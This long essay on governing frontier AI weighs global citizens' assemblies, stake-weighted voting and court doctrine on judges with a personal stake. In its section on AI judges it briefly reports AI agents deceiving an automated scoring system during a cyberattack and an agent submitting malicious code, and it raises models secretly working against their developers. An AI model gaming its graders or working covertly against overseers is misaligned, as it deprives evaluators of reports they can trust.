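Under the all-affected principle, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to this simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle to the basic democratic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The word "significantly" matters because almost any decision affects almost everyone a little.

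In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a demanding version of the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. He argued that countries are convenient units for voting because people who live together usually affect one another's interests. That reason for excluding people across the border no longer applies when a decision affects them too. Releasing an AI agent that can break into a server in any country is a very clear example of such a decision.

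An official needs a list of the people affected before holding the vote, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide. In the million-person example, 10,000 people lose if the developer deploys without the safeguard, and 4,000 lose if it deploys with the safeguard. If the voters reject the system, nobody loses 400 units, but 990,000 people miss out on a gain.

Another vote doesn't settle who should have a say. In 2006 the city of Stockholm held a referendum on charging drivers to enter the centre. As *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) recounts, many people thought that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. Their exclusion mattered because city voters approved the charge, while most of the suburbs that held their own votes rejected it. Sweden could have held an earlier referendum on whom to include, but somebody would still have had to decide who could vote in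 that one.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any available option might affect. For frontier AI, that is practically everyone alive. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between groups of voters, which was its original purpose. It also questions why people with unequal interests should get equal votes. A customer who stands to gain 10 units and a patient who stands to lose 400 are both affected, but the patient has much more at stake.

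A vote of all humanity is easier to justify for decisions about a technology that can harm people anywhere than for most other decisions. Drawing lots makes it feasible, because a few hundred participants can stand in for eight billion people.

### A witness that rivals would believe

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly of this kind in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They start from the race between companies, and between the United States and China, which makes each side afraid to slow down first.

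Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only when he no longer trusts the others to stay.

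Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company and a lead over its rivals is worth 4. A company that slows down while any rival races gets nothing. If it has n rivals and each independently slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth

10 × pⁿ

With five rivals and p at 80 per cent, that comes to about 3.3, so the company races. At 90 per cent it comes to about 5.9, so the company slows. A modest increase in trust changes the outcome without coercion.

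Outside evaluators can supply some of that trust by reporting whether a company is keeping to its promised pace. Landemore and Tang welcome the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, but don't think they are enough. The companies engage these evaluators and write the thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose adding a witness credible to all parties, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

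An assembly would help more with setting the threshold than with establishing the facts. Its members can't read a company's training logs, so they would have to rely on evaluators, and a Chinese official who distrusts an American evaluator's report won't trust it more because the assembly has read it. But the assembly could replace the companies' thresholds with its own and insist on evaluators from several countries.

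The proposal also depends on the race being a stag hunt. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this might value the lead at 12 rather than 4. They would then race even if they were certain that everyone else would slow down, so no witness could persuade them to slow down.

### A consultation through chatbots

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had put forward a different plan. She would prefer a global process held mostly in person, but fears there isn't time. Her plan therefore has three tiers, beginning with the quickest:

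1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, with results for each region as well as for the world.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with one another online, in groups run by AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

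She has some evidence that the first tier could work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, that model was less biased than the standard one. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries within a week.

But all 81,000 were Claude users. Even chatbots with a billion users reach only their own users, and outsiders by definition don't use the system that harms them. Some outsiders use a different chatbot, and the later tiers could bring in the rest. Until then, the draft would mostly reflect the wishes of people inside the market.

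Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early democratic constitutions that men wrote without women. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models appeared more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. A model with these leanings could distort the answers it summarised.

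The companies would run the first tier in this plan, but the September proposal requires independence from them. The two could be compatible if the later assembly were free to reject the companies' draft. However, a draft that millions of people had helped write would be hard to reject, and its wording and omissions would probably influence everything that followed.

### Which questions an assembly should get

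*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) distinguishes four jobs. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, but badly suited to investigating technical incidents, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to information that would be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials have to act quickly, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may do. Afterwards, it can review whether they stayed within those limits.

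Under this approach, specialists would investigate the agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack. An assembly could decide in advance when an official may shut down a company's internal agents, and judge later whether the official waited too long. To set that threshold, members would need specialists to estimate how much benefit would be lost at each level of risk.

### What real assemblies have done

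DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes around the world. Only a few have dealt with AI or included people from many countries.

| Assembly | Members | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 from around the world | Online meetings with interpreters | A declaration for the UN climate conference |
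| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time, from several countries | Discussion in small groups online | Opinions on how chatbots should behave |
| Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts, 2024 | 447 | Online, at tables of ten | Proposals that a whole table could accept |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days in person | 20 proposals on AI |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 from all 27 EU states | Three sessions over three months | 23 recommendations, partly on AI |

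The Global Assembly comes closest to what Landemore and Tang want. Its organisers chose 100 points on a map by lottery, with populous places more likely to be chosen. Local groups near each point found candidates, and a second lottery selected members who together resembled the world's population in age, sex, education and views on climate change. Fortune (2023) describes the assembly as a pilot on the sidelines of the UN conference. Governments had no duty to respond to its declaration.

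Meta ran its forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 2023 forum took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or behave like humans, as long as users are told. These are sensible questions for a company to ask, but they concern how it treats its own users.

Taiwan's assembly dealt with fraudulent adverts in which criminals used AI to insert famous faces. The people affected had good reason to feel like outsiders. Tang, then a minister, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose the 447 members from those who replied. At each table, an AI system showed transcripts and encouraged quiet people to speak. That July, Taiwan passed a law that makes large advertising platforms verify who pays for their adverts. It is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed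 to the law.

The best documented case is the Swiss assembly described in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The center wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Only 177 of them were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these 177, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the assembly would resemble the population.

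The adjustment helped balance the group by education. Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 44 per cent had been to university, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final members. But it couldn't add the nine in ten people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who didn't feel familiar with AI, and 87 per cent of those who did reply had already used an AI tool. Such a process is most likely to miss people who don't use AI, which is a problem if its purpose is to hear from people outside the developer's market.

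The members proposed a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force against cybercrime and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of the 20 proposals sets a level of risk above which a company must not deploy a system. None of the assemblies in the table was asked to set such a limit, so claims that assemblies are good at setting AI risk thresholds rest on analogies.

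### Competence

The most encouraging analogy is from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976. In this research, scientists splice genes from one species into another, and some residents feared that it would release new diseases. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the city set up a board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who held hearings for months. They let the research go ahead with safeguards much like those that scientists had recommended the year before.

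The residents considered a frightening technical subject and neither banned it nor approved it without scrutiny. The similarity to the scientists' safeguards could mean either that lay people reached a sound conclusion themselves or that they deferred to experts. Observer also credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, although the presence of Harvard and MIT must have been a major reason too.

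A British jury this year came closer to setting thresholds. Over three online sessions, the country's data protection regulator asked 20 members of the public about devices that record or alter brain activity. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that the jurors accepted lower barriers for consumer devices that only read signals, but wanted devices that send signals into the brain to be tested to medical standards. They did not attach numbers to these thresholds.

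Members are likely to struggle most with the numbers. If all eight billion people bore a yearly risk of death of one in a million, about 8,000 would die each year. The risk sounds tiny as a probability, so an assembly might choose a different threshold after hearing the number of deaths. Organisers should give members both figures.

### Control of the agenda and the briefing

Whoever chooses an assembly's figures, speakers and questions can influence its verdict, even without speaking to members in private. The EPFL AI Center organised and partly funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the main expert presentation, which covered open AI models and Swiss initiatives, among other topics. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one example of where it should go.

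There is no sign that anyone acted improperly. The members also named other universities, chose their own priority issues and heard from two politicians and a representative of another organisation. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But people notice a biased speaker more easily than a missing one, so the high score is weak evidence that the briefing covered everything important.

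The risk would be greater under a proposal in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI*. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions, documents that set out how AI models should behave. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials for the council's three-month briefing, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would probably help to vet them. The members would not write the constitutions themselves, and the pool they chose from would include texts from the frontier labs. If every text in the pool allowed the same harm to outsiders, the council could not choose one that ruled it out.

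An assembly is safer if its members can call their own witnesses and add options to the list. Organisers could also let opposing sides check the briefing, so that a developer and a group of its victims can each object to what the other has left out.

### Authority

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raised a deeper objection in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020). If an assembly's decision is binding, everyone who wasn't drawn has to obey people they didn't choose and can't remove. The members' resemblance to the population doesn't solve this problem, because deliberation changes people. The Swiss members viewed AI more favourably after four days than at the beginning, so they no longer quite held the views of the population they had been chosen to resemble. Lafont thinks assemblies should try to persuade other citizens instead of deciding for them.

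This argument is strong against replacing an elected parliament with an assembly, but weaker for outsiders abroad. A Kenyan who wasn't drawn by lot for a global assembly would have to defer to strangers. At present, though, she has to defer to OpenAI's executives, who don't resemble her, haven't heard her neighbours' evidence and stand to gain from what they decide.

If assemblies only advise, the people they advise can ignore them. The European Commission says that the 23 recommendations from its latest panel will "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for assemblies, claims that the government has put more than 60 per cent of them into practice, but in early 2021 the convention's members gave the government's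 treatment of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

AI companies have a similar record. OpenAI paid for ten experiments in public input in 2023, and Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She expects a global constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. A company that has to decide next week whether to release a model may feel little pressure from such a document.

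The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* recommends that researchers pay less attention to groups chosen by lot and more to lasting democratic publics. Unlike an assembly that has disbanded, a patients' association or a trade union will still be there a year later to check whether a developer has kept to the threshold, and it can put pressure on the developer if it hasn't.

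### Speed

New models can arrive faster than an assembly can finish its work. The Swiss assembly met in November and published its report in February, and the proposed American council would spend three months just on its briefing. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. The British jury on brain devices finished in two weeks, but it had only 20 members and its findings weren't meant to represent public opinion.

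An assembly could, however, set a threshold that lasts several years, and specialists could apply it to each release. Aviation regulators, for example, don't choose a new acceptable rate of fatal failures for each aircraft. New kinds of harm that the original members hadn't considered would be harder to handle, and having an assembly already in place would help. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests a body that would pay existing assemblies to take on AI questions, for example by asking a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment.

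### A panel of 100

Suppose that an assembly has authority, good briefing materials and enough time, and that its 100 members come at random from the million people in the example. One person in 100 stands to lose 400 units. The chance that none of the members is one of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such panels would contain nobody from the group the decision would ruin. To be 95 per cent sure of including at least one, the organisers would need 299 members. The same calculation applies to countries. Kenya has about 0.7 per cent of the world's people, so a purely random world panel of 100 would have no Kenyan about half the time.

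Including one loser on the panel doesn't change the result if everyone votes for their own interests. The panel would approve the deployment by 99 votes to 1, despite a net loss to the population of 1,210,000 units. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI tools to let tens of thousands of people deliberate together while still talking in small groups, but a larger panel would have the same problem. A panel of 10,000 would include about 100 losers, who would be outvoted 9,900 to 100. If the whole population voted, the deployment would pass by 990,000 to 10,000. It passes in each case because the panel accurately represents the population, and a simple majority counts how many people gain or lose but not how much.

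The result reverses if nobody knows in advance who the losers will be. If any of the 800,000 outsiders might be among the 10,000, each has a 1.25 per cent chance of losing 400 units and otherwise gains 1, for an average loss of about 4 units. On a typical panel, the 20 customers would vote for the deployment and the 80 outsiders against it. Harsanyi and Rawls built theories of impartiality on this kind of ignorance. Majority voting is therefore most dangerous to people who already know that they will be harmed, such as the staff of hospitals with old computers, because everyone else can vote for the deployment without fearing the same harm.

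Members might also vote for what they think is right rather than for what benefits them, as advocates of deliberation hope, and 99 people might well change their minds after listening to the hundredth. But a minority has little security if its protection depends on the majority's generosity.

### More seats, witnesses and vetoes

Organisers can reserve seats for people who are especially exposed. Opinion researchers often over-sample small groups similarly, and the Swiss organisers already adjusted their draw for education and age. But members in 25 reserved seats out of 100 would still lose a vote by 75 to 25. If approval required two thirds of the votes, 34 exposed members could block a proposal. They could also block the version of the example in which only 700 people lose and total gains are ten times total losses.

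A more precise method would give each person votes in proportion to what they have at stake, a principle that Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended in 2010. On a typical panel, the one loser would have 400 votes, the 20 customers would share 200, and the other 79 members would have one each. The panel would reject the deployment by 400 to 279, but if the whole population voted on the same basis, it would approve the version with 700 losers. Both results match the totals. But somebody has to estimate the stakes before the vote, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. If the estimates were perfect, the vote would only reproduce the result of the evaluator's calculation.

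Victims can also testify without sitting on the panel. Members would then hear what a loss of 400 units does to a family, which they can't learn from a total in a briefing paper. They would still need the totals, because one person's testimony doesn't show whether 700 or 10,000 people have suffered the same loss. Victims who never learned of the harm can't testify. Relatives, doctors or people harmed by similar attacks could speak in their place, though less directly.

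A veto gives the exposed group more power than either of these. Taiwan's assembly came fairly close to a veto. As Tang describes it, a table could put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with. This keeps out extreme proposals, but it would not protect a group of 1 per cent well. Its members would sit at only about 4 of the 44 tables, and an idea they blocked there could still go forward from the other 40.

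If instead every person at risk had a veto over the whole decision, the developer would have to negotiate. Everyone could agree to the outcome that full liability would produce, in which the developer buys the safeguard, compensates the 4,000 people who would still be harmed, and keeps 100,000 units. But any one person could refuse to agree unless given those 100,000 units. Giving the veto to the group, to use by majority vote, would prevent one person from blocking the agreement.

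A group veto needs a list of members, and for many AI harms, such as the Medicare breach, nobody could draw one up beforehand. Organisations that represent likely targets, such as hospital associations or the maintainers of open-source software, would probably have to hold the veto on everyone's behalf, which would mean judging a risk they face themselves.

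## Whether a judge who is affected by the outcome can be impartial

A hospital association with a veto over AI deployments would know a lot about the harm, but its members would also be likely victims. A developer could fairly object that such a judge isn't neutral. The trouble is that the same objection seems to apply to everyone else, which leads to a short argument:

1. A fair judge has no stake in the case.
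2. Frontier AI affects everyone, so everyone has a stake in whether a developer may deploy it.
3. Therefore nobody can judge a deployment fairly.

This conclusion would mostly help developers. A deployment goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so if nobody else is fit to judge, the developer's own decision stands.

The claim that frontier AI affects everyone is true of only some risks. A pandemic started with a model's help could reach anybody. But the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal did not affect most people outside Australia, and a retired judge in Uruguay with no AI shares could have assessed it with nothing to gain or lose. The argument that nobody can judge impartially because everyone is affected therefore applies mainly to the largest risks and to general rules about deployment. In those cases it depends on the claim that a fair judge has no stake in the outcome, which courts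 have been testing for centuries.

### The rule against judging one's own case

The rule that no one may be a judge in their own case, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, goes back to Roman law. In Bonham's Case of 1610, the English judge Edward Coke applied it to a college of physicians that could fine or imprison people for practising without a licence. He objected that the college's officers were both judges and parties. One could object in much the same way to an AI standards body that certified its own founders.

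Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, presided over a dispute between a canal company and a landowner, and it emerged that he owned a substantial number of shares in the company. In *William Dimes v. The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords held that he should not have sat, because no judge with a financial interest in the outcome should decide a case. Nobody had suggested that the shares influenced him. With a strict rule like this, nobody has to work out what was going on in the judge's mind, which can't be known.

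Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, quotes two reasons Thomas Hobbes gave for the rule that no one should judge their own case. First, people act for their own benefit, so they are likely to judge their own disputes badly. Second, even if one party could judge well, fairness would require letting the other party judge too. The second reason applies even if nobody is biased. If OpenAI may judge the attack on Hugging Face because it is knowledgeable and means well, Hugging Face can claim the same right on the same grounds.

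### A judge with an electricity bill

American courts have had to deal with interests that, unlike Lord Cottenham's shares, a judge has in common with nearly everyone nearby.

In the Fourth Circuit's *In Re Virginia Electric and Power Company* (1976), a utility was suing a shipbuilder for $152 million over pump supports for a nuclear power station. Part of the claim was for extra fuel costs that the utility had passed on to its customers, including the trial judge. An accounting firm estimated that he might get a refund of $70 to $100. He would get it only if the utility won and collected the full amount and a state commission then ordered a refund, which might be spread over as long as 40 years.

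The judge was confident that he could be impartial, but he stepped aside because he thought a new federal statute required it. His reasoning also ruled out the other federal judges in Virginia. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned his decision and told him to reconsider.

The appeals court distinguished owning something from merely standing to benefit. A judge who owns part of a company in the case, or part of the property in dispute, has to step aside "however small" the holding. Any other interest disqualifies a judge only if the outcome could substantially affect it, which depends on how large and how remote the interest is. The court thought a chance to benefit equally with all other customers was less suspect than ownership.

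The law doesn't require a fair judge to have no stake, since a possible $100 refund did not bar the judge, though a single share in the utility would have. But the court relied on the refund being small and unlikely as well as shared. The Alabama Judicial Inquiry Commission (2022) similarly advises that a judge who is a utility's customer must weigh the size and remoteness of any benefit or loss, and must step aside if the outcome could substantially affect that interest. According to OpenJurist's *New Orleans Public Service Inc v. United Gas Pipe Line Company*, a judge also can't sit if they belong to a class of people suing together in the case, however large the class is.

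It also matters who shares the interest. Virginia's electricity customers all stood to gain from a judgment against the shipbuilder, which didn't share that interest. If each refund had been worth $10,000, the shipbuilder would have had good reason to want a judge from another state. The same applies to frontier AI. In the earlier example, residents of the developer's country gained 596,000 units in total, while people elsewhere lost 1,806,000. A judge from the developer's country may have the same stake as their neighbours, but that wouldn't reassure a Kenyan who stands to lose.

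### Two kinds of interest on one court

An Alabama case allows a direct comparison because the judges had different interests in the same dispute. The insurer Aetna had refused to pay about $1,400 of a hospital bill. A jury awarded the patient and her husband $3.5 million in punitive damages, and the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. Justice Embry, who wrote the opinion, was himself suing insurers over unpaid claims, including one suit on behalf of all state employees in a Blue Cross insurance plan. The ruling against Aetna strengthened his own case, which he later settled for $30,000.

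In *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Alabama Justice Embry had acted as a judge in his own case. It didn't have to establish that the money had swayed him, only that it would have tempted an average judge. The other Alabama justices, as members of the insurance plan, might also have received something from the Blue Cross lawsuit, but the Court found this interest too slight for the Constitution to require their disqualification.

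The comparison is imperfect because there was no evidence that the other justices knew about the Blue Cross lawsuit when they ruled on Aetna's case, and two of them later took steps to leave the group of claimants. But it supports a distinction between a personal stake, such as Embry's lawsuit, and a small stake shared with a large group.

Three U.S. Supreme Court justices added that Embry's participation would have been wrong even if his vote hadn't decided the case, because judges influence one another in private discussion. Citizens' assemblies have the same reason to worry about a single member whom a developer has promised a job. That member has only one vote in 100 but can spend several days persuading the other 99.

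A later case about judges' salaries suggests another reason to treat shared stakes differently. The Constitution forbids Congress from reducing federal judges' pay while they are in office. In *United States v. Hatter* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless allowed Congress to charge judges a "non-discriminatory tax laid generally" on the population, but not to apply a Social Security rule that singled them out. The Heritage Foundation's *Judicial Compensation Clause* explains that most other federal employees, unlike judges, could opt out of the Social Security payments.

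*Hatter* was about protecting judges from political pressure, not about judges ruling on their own disputes, but the reasoning carries over. A developer can withdraw one evaluator's fees or access after an unwelcome report. A danger that everyone shares, such as a pandemic, is hard to use as a bribe or a threat because the developer can't expose that evaluator alone to it.

### When every judge has the same interest

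Sometimes every available judge has a real interest in the outcome. In the late 1970s Congress cancelled or reduced four annual pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges. Thirteen judges sued on behalf of judges throughout the federal courts, so every judge who could hear the case was affected by its result.

In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge sit when every available judge has the same interest. The Court traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because no one else could be appointed. It reasoned that disqualification laws are meant for cases where another judge can take over. If they barred every judge, the people suing would have no court to hear them and the public would never get an answer.

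The justices then ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two. This is mildly reassuring, since a court that cared only about its own pay would have found for the judges every time. But the justices had a fairly clear legal test, which was that Congress could cancel a pay rise before it took effect but not afterwards. Someone deciding how many hospital break-ins are acceptable has no comparable test, so a personal interest can more easily influence the answer.

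The courts also took the conflict of interest into account, even though it was unavoidable. The trial court assigned the first lawsuit to a newly appointed judge who didn't belong to either group of claimants. The Supreme Court still considered him interested in the outcome, but he was further from the dispute than his colleagues.

Canada's Supreme Court applied the rule to a slightly different problem in 1998. A year earlier it had found that Alberta, Manitoba and Prince Edward Island set provincial judges' pay in a way that left the judges too dependent on the government. That finding cast doubt on many criminal cases. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer held that a judge who lacks independence is sometimes better than no judge, so the earlier verdicts could stand unless someone showed that they had caused considerable injustice. He also warned against using the rule more than necessary, and the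 Court gave governments until September 1998 to set up independent pay commissions.

These limits would make sense for AI too. The rule of necessity doesn't entitle a developer to judge its own release while evaluators with smaller stakes are available. It might justify relying on evaluators whom developers pay, because there are few others, but only while governments arrange a better way to fund evaluators.

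Vermeule doubts that the rule of necessity is necessary. He suggests that if a case can't proceed without a biased judge, perhaps it shouldn't proceed, and judges who want more pay should seek it through politics like everyone else. This is a fair objection to *Will*, because Congress had already made a decision that could stand. The objection is much weaker for frontier AI. If outside judges decline to assess a new model because they are all affected by it, the developer, which has more at stake than most of them, decides instead.

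### What impartiality costs

Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, objects more broadly to the rule against judging one's own case, calling it a "misleading half-truth". American legislators set their own salaries, and many draw the boundaries of their own electoral districts. Regulatory agencies decide cases they bring themselves. He thinks impartiality is one of several good qualities in an institution, and that institutions should sometimes give up a little of it to get more of the others.

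One of those qualities is expertise. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn about it, so excluding them can leave the least informed people in charge. Another is independence from other institutions. If the president set legislators' salaries, legislators would no longer profit from their own votes, but the president could use their pay to control them. The third is what Vermeule calls energy, the motivation to act. The open-source maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code had a personal reason to be vigilant that a distant official might have lacked.

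A developer could use the same list to argue that it should judge itself, since it knows its models best and has a strong incentive to be attentive. One of Vermeule's examples suggests why this would be a mistake. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players decide whether balls land in on their own side of the court, because referees are expensive. This works up to a point, since a player who cheats can expect the opponent to do the same. It tends to break down late in the match, when the most important points leave little time for retaliation. Outsiders don't have even this protection, because a developer that judges itself makes all the judgments, so they have no way to respond in kind.

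Vermeule also points out that there are ways to limit self-dealing besides removing an interested judge. The US Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members, which could tempt a majority to get rid of its opponents, but expulsion requires a two-thirds vote. A hospital association could similarly keep its veto but be allowed to use it only if two thirds of its member hospitals agreed and it published its reasons.

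He doesn't claim to have a formula for how much impartiality to give up. The right amount depends on the institution, and he expects its designers to rely on informed guesses. His argument therefore defeats the objection that an affected person can never judge, but it can't show that any particular affected person should judge.

### When a stake changes the verdict

A simple model makes the difference between shared and personal stakes more precise. Suppose a judge approves a deployment if

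T + k·s > 0

where T is the total effect on everyone, s is what the judge personally gains or loses, and k is the extra weight that the judge gives to their own stake. A judge who counts everyone equally, like the ideal observer that some philosophers imagine, has a k of zero. A judge with a k of 1,000 would let strangers lose about 1,000 units in order to gain one.

In the million-person example, T is −1,210,000, so a judge who goes by the total should reject the deployment. The table shows how selfish different judges would have to be to approve it.

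| Judge | Personal stake (s) | Wrongly approves if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who gains | 1 | 1,210,000 |
| Customer | 10 | 121,000 |
| Evaluator promised 50,000 units if the system launches | 50,000 | 24.2 |

The customer would have to care more than 121,000 times as much about their own gain as about a stranger's, while the evaluator would have to care only roughly 25 times as much. That doesn't require unusual greed, since plenty of decent people spend far more than 25 times as much on themselves as on any stranger. How often money changes auditors' findings is a separate, empirical question.

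In the model, a small stake can also do only limited damage. A judge reaches the wrong verdict only if k·s exceeds the total effect in size and has the opposite sign. With a k of 1,000, the customer could wrongly approve only a deployment with a net loss below 10,000 units, or a hundredth of a unit per person. With the same k, the evaluator could approve one that caused everyone else a combined loss of nearly 50 million units.

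This helps explain why the panel of 100 in the earlier example approved the harmful deployment by 99 votes to 1. Its members considered only what was good for themselves, which is like having an unlimited k. If they had tried to judge the total effect, all 100 would have rejected the deployment, even with a k of 1,000. So it matters a great deal whether organisers ask members "Is this good for you?" or "Is this good overall?"

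A stake that everyone shares equally can't change the verdict at all. If there are N people and each has the same stake, then s = T/N, and the judge's formula becomes

T + k·T/N = T × (1 + k/N)

The expression in brackets is always positive, so the result has the same sign as T however selfish the judge is. If a million people, including the judge, each lost 1.21 units, even a completely selfish judge would reject the deployment. The best reply to the claim that nobody can judge a technology that affects everyone is that if it affected everyone equally, anyone acting in their own interest would reach the right answer.

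### Where stakes are unequal

People's stakes are never quite equal, even when they face the same danger. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and a 1 in 100 chance of producing a cure for a fatal disease. The cure would give each patient ten more years.

| Person | Years left without the system | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the disease | 2 | 0.1 years | 0.002 years | about +36 days |
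| Healthy 25-year-old | 60 | None | 0.06 years | about −22 days |

The patient and the 25-year-old have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the catastrophe, but only the patient has good reason to want the system. Wealth creates similar differences. A person with a pension invested in AI companies gains from a launch, and a person in a rich country may be better able to recover from a cyberattack. Hospitals with old computers are more exposed than hospitals with new ones. The fact that everyone shares the risk is therefore a weak defence of any particular judge.

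More judges won't help if their stakes are all similar. A commission of twelve wealthy shareholders may be just as biased as one wealthy shareholder. A mixed group is better, because its members' interests partly offset one another, but whoever chooses it has to know which differences matter. Age and health would be important in the table above, while where people work might matter more for a cyberattack.

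Victims can also have large stakes, which may lead them to reject good deployments. In the version of the million-person example with only 700 losers, the total effect is about +2,520,000. A single loser, who stands to lose 400 units, would wrongly reject the deployment only if k were above about 6,300. But an association that represents all 700 has a combined stake of −280,000 and would wrongly reject it if k were above 9. The association's job is to give extra weight to its members, so its evidence is valuable, but making it the only judge is risky.

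In the model, the judge also knows T, but a personal stake may distort a judge's view of the facts before they weigh anyone's interests. Suppose again that either all 10,000 people lose 400 units or none do, while everyone else's gains are certain. The expected total is −210,000 if the probability of harm is 75 per cent and +190,000 if it is 65 per cent. An evaluator who wants a launch might sincerely believe the lower estimate and approve the system, even with a k of zero. Publishing the evidence behind an estimate so that others can check it would be a better safeguard here than asking evaluators to be less selfish.

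### An AI system as the judge

Unlike people, an AI system has no savings, pension or hospital operation at risk, but its developer's stake could still affect its verdict. The few companies that make the most capable models also make the products that need judging. A developer chooses what its model learns from and which answers to reward during training, and could make the model lenient towards launches without intending to. Using a rival's model would create the opposite problem, since the rival could benefit from a harsh verdict.

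An AI judge might also favour answers that resemble its own, which would matter if it were assessing a newer version of itself. Evaluators could test for this by having people grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the AI judge scored its own model's answers 8 points higher than people did, and other models' answers 2 points higher, its favouritism would be 6 points. But this test works only if people can grade the answers well, and they would be most tempted to rely on an AI judge when they can't.

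AI graders also make mistakes that have nothing to do with favouritism. In the multilingual tests that Singapore led, for example, the automated grader sometimes accepted harmful information because a warning came before it. A grader with a consistent flaw can do more harm than a biased person on a mixed panel, because thousands of copies of it will all make the same mistake.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, wants AI systems to be evaluated for the particular ways people use them rather than with general tests. She compares this to medicine, where regulators test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. Even a neutral AI judge could miss a danger to a hospital in Nairobi if it gave a model a single safety score.

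The systems being assessed may also try to deceive the judge, as OpenAI's agents did with an automated scoring system during the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators checking whether a model is secretly working against its developers can't simply trust the judgment of a closely related model, which might have the same hidden fault.

AI systems can still do much of the work of assessing harm. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to analyse material they had no time to read themselves, and more capable models will probably do this better. Even a perfectly accurate model would need somebody to tell it how much risk is acceptable and whether a loss in Kenya counts as much as one in California, and whoever gave those instructions would have a stake in the answer.

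## What an impartial verdict would be

A judge who sets their own stake aside and favours nobody still has to know how to weigh everyone else's stakes. Someone who tosses a coin to decide who gets a family heirloom favours nobody, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people would say that the claims to it had not been adequately considered.

Philosophers and economists have proposed more useful tests. Most are methods for judging impartially despite having a stake in the outcome, so they don't require a disinterested judge.

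| Judge | Must know | Must ignore | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's impartial spectator (1759) | How the case looks from each side | The extra size their own interests seem to have | Anyone whom the conduct can help or hurt |
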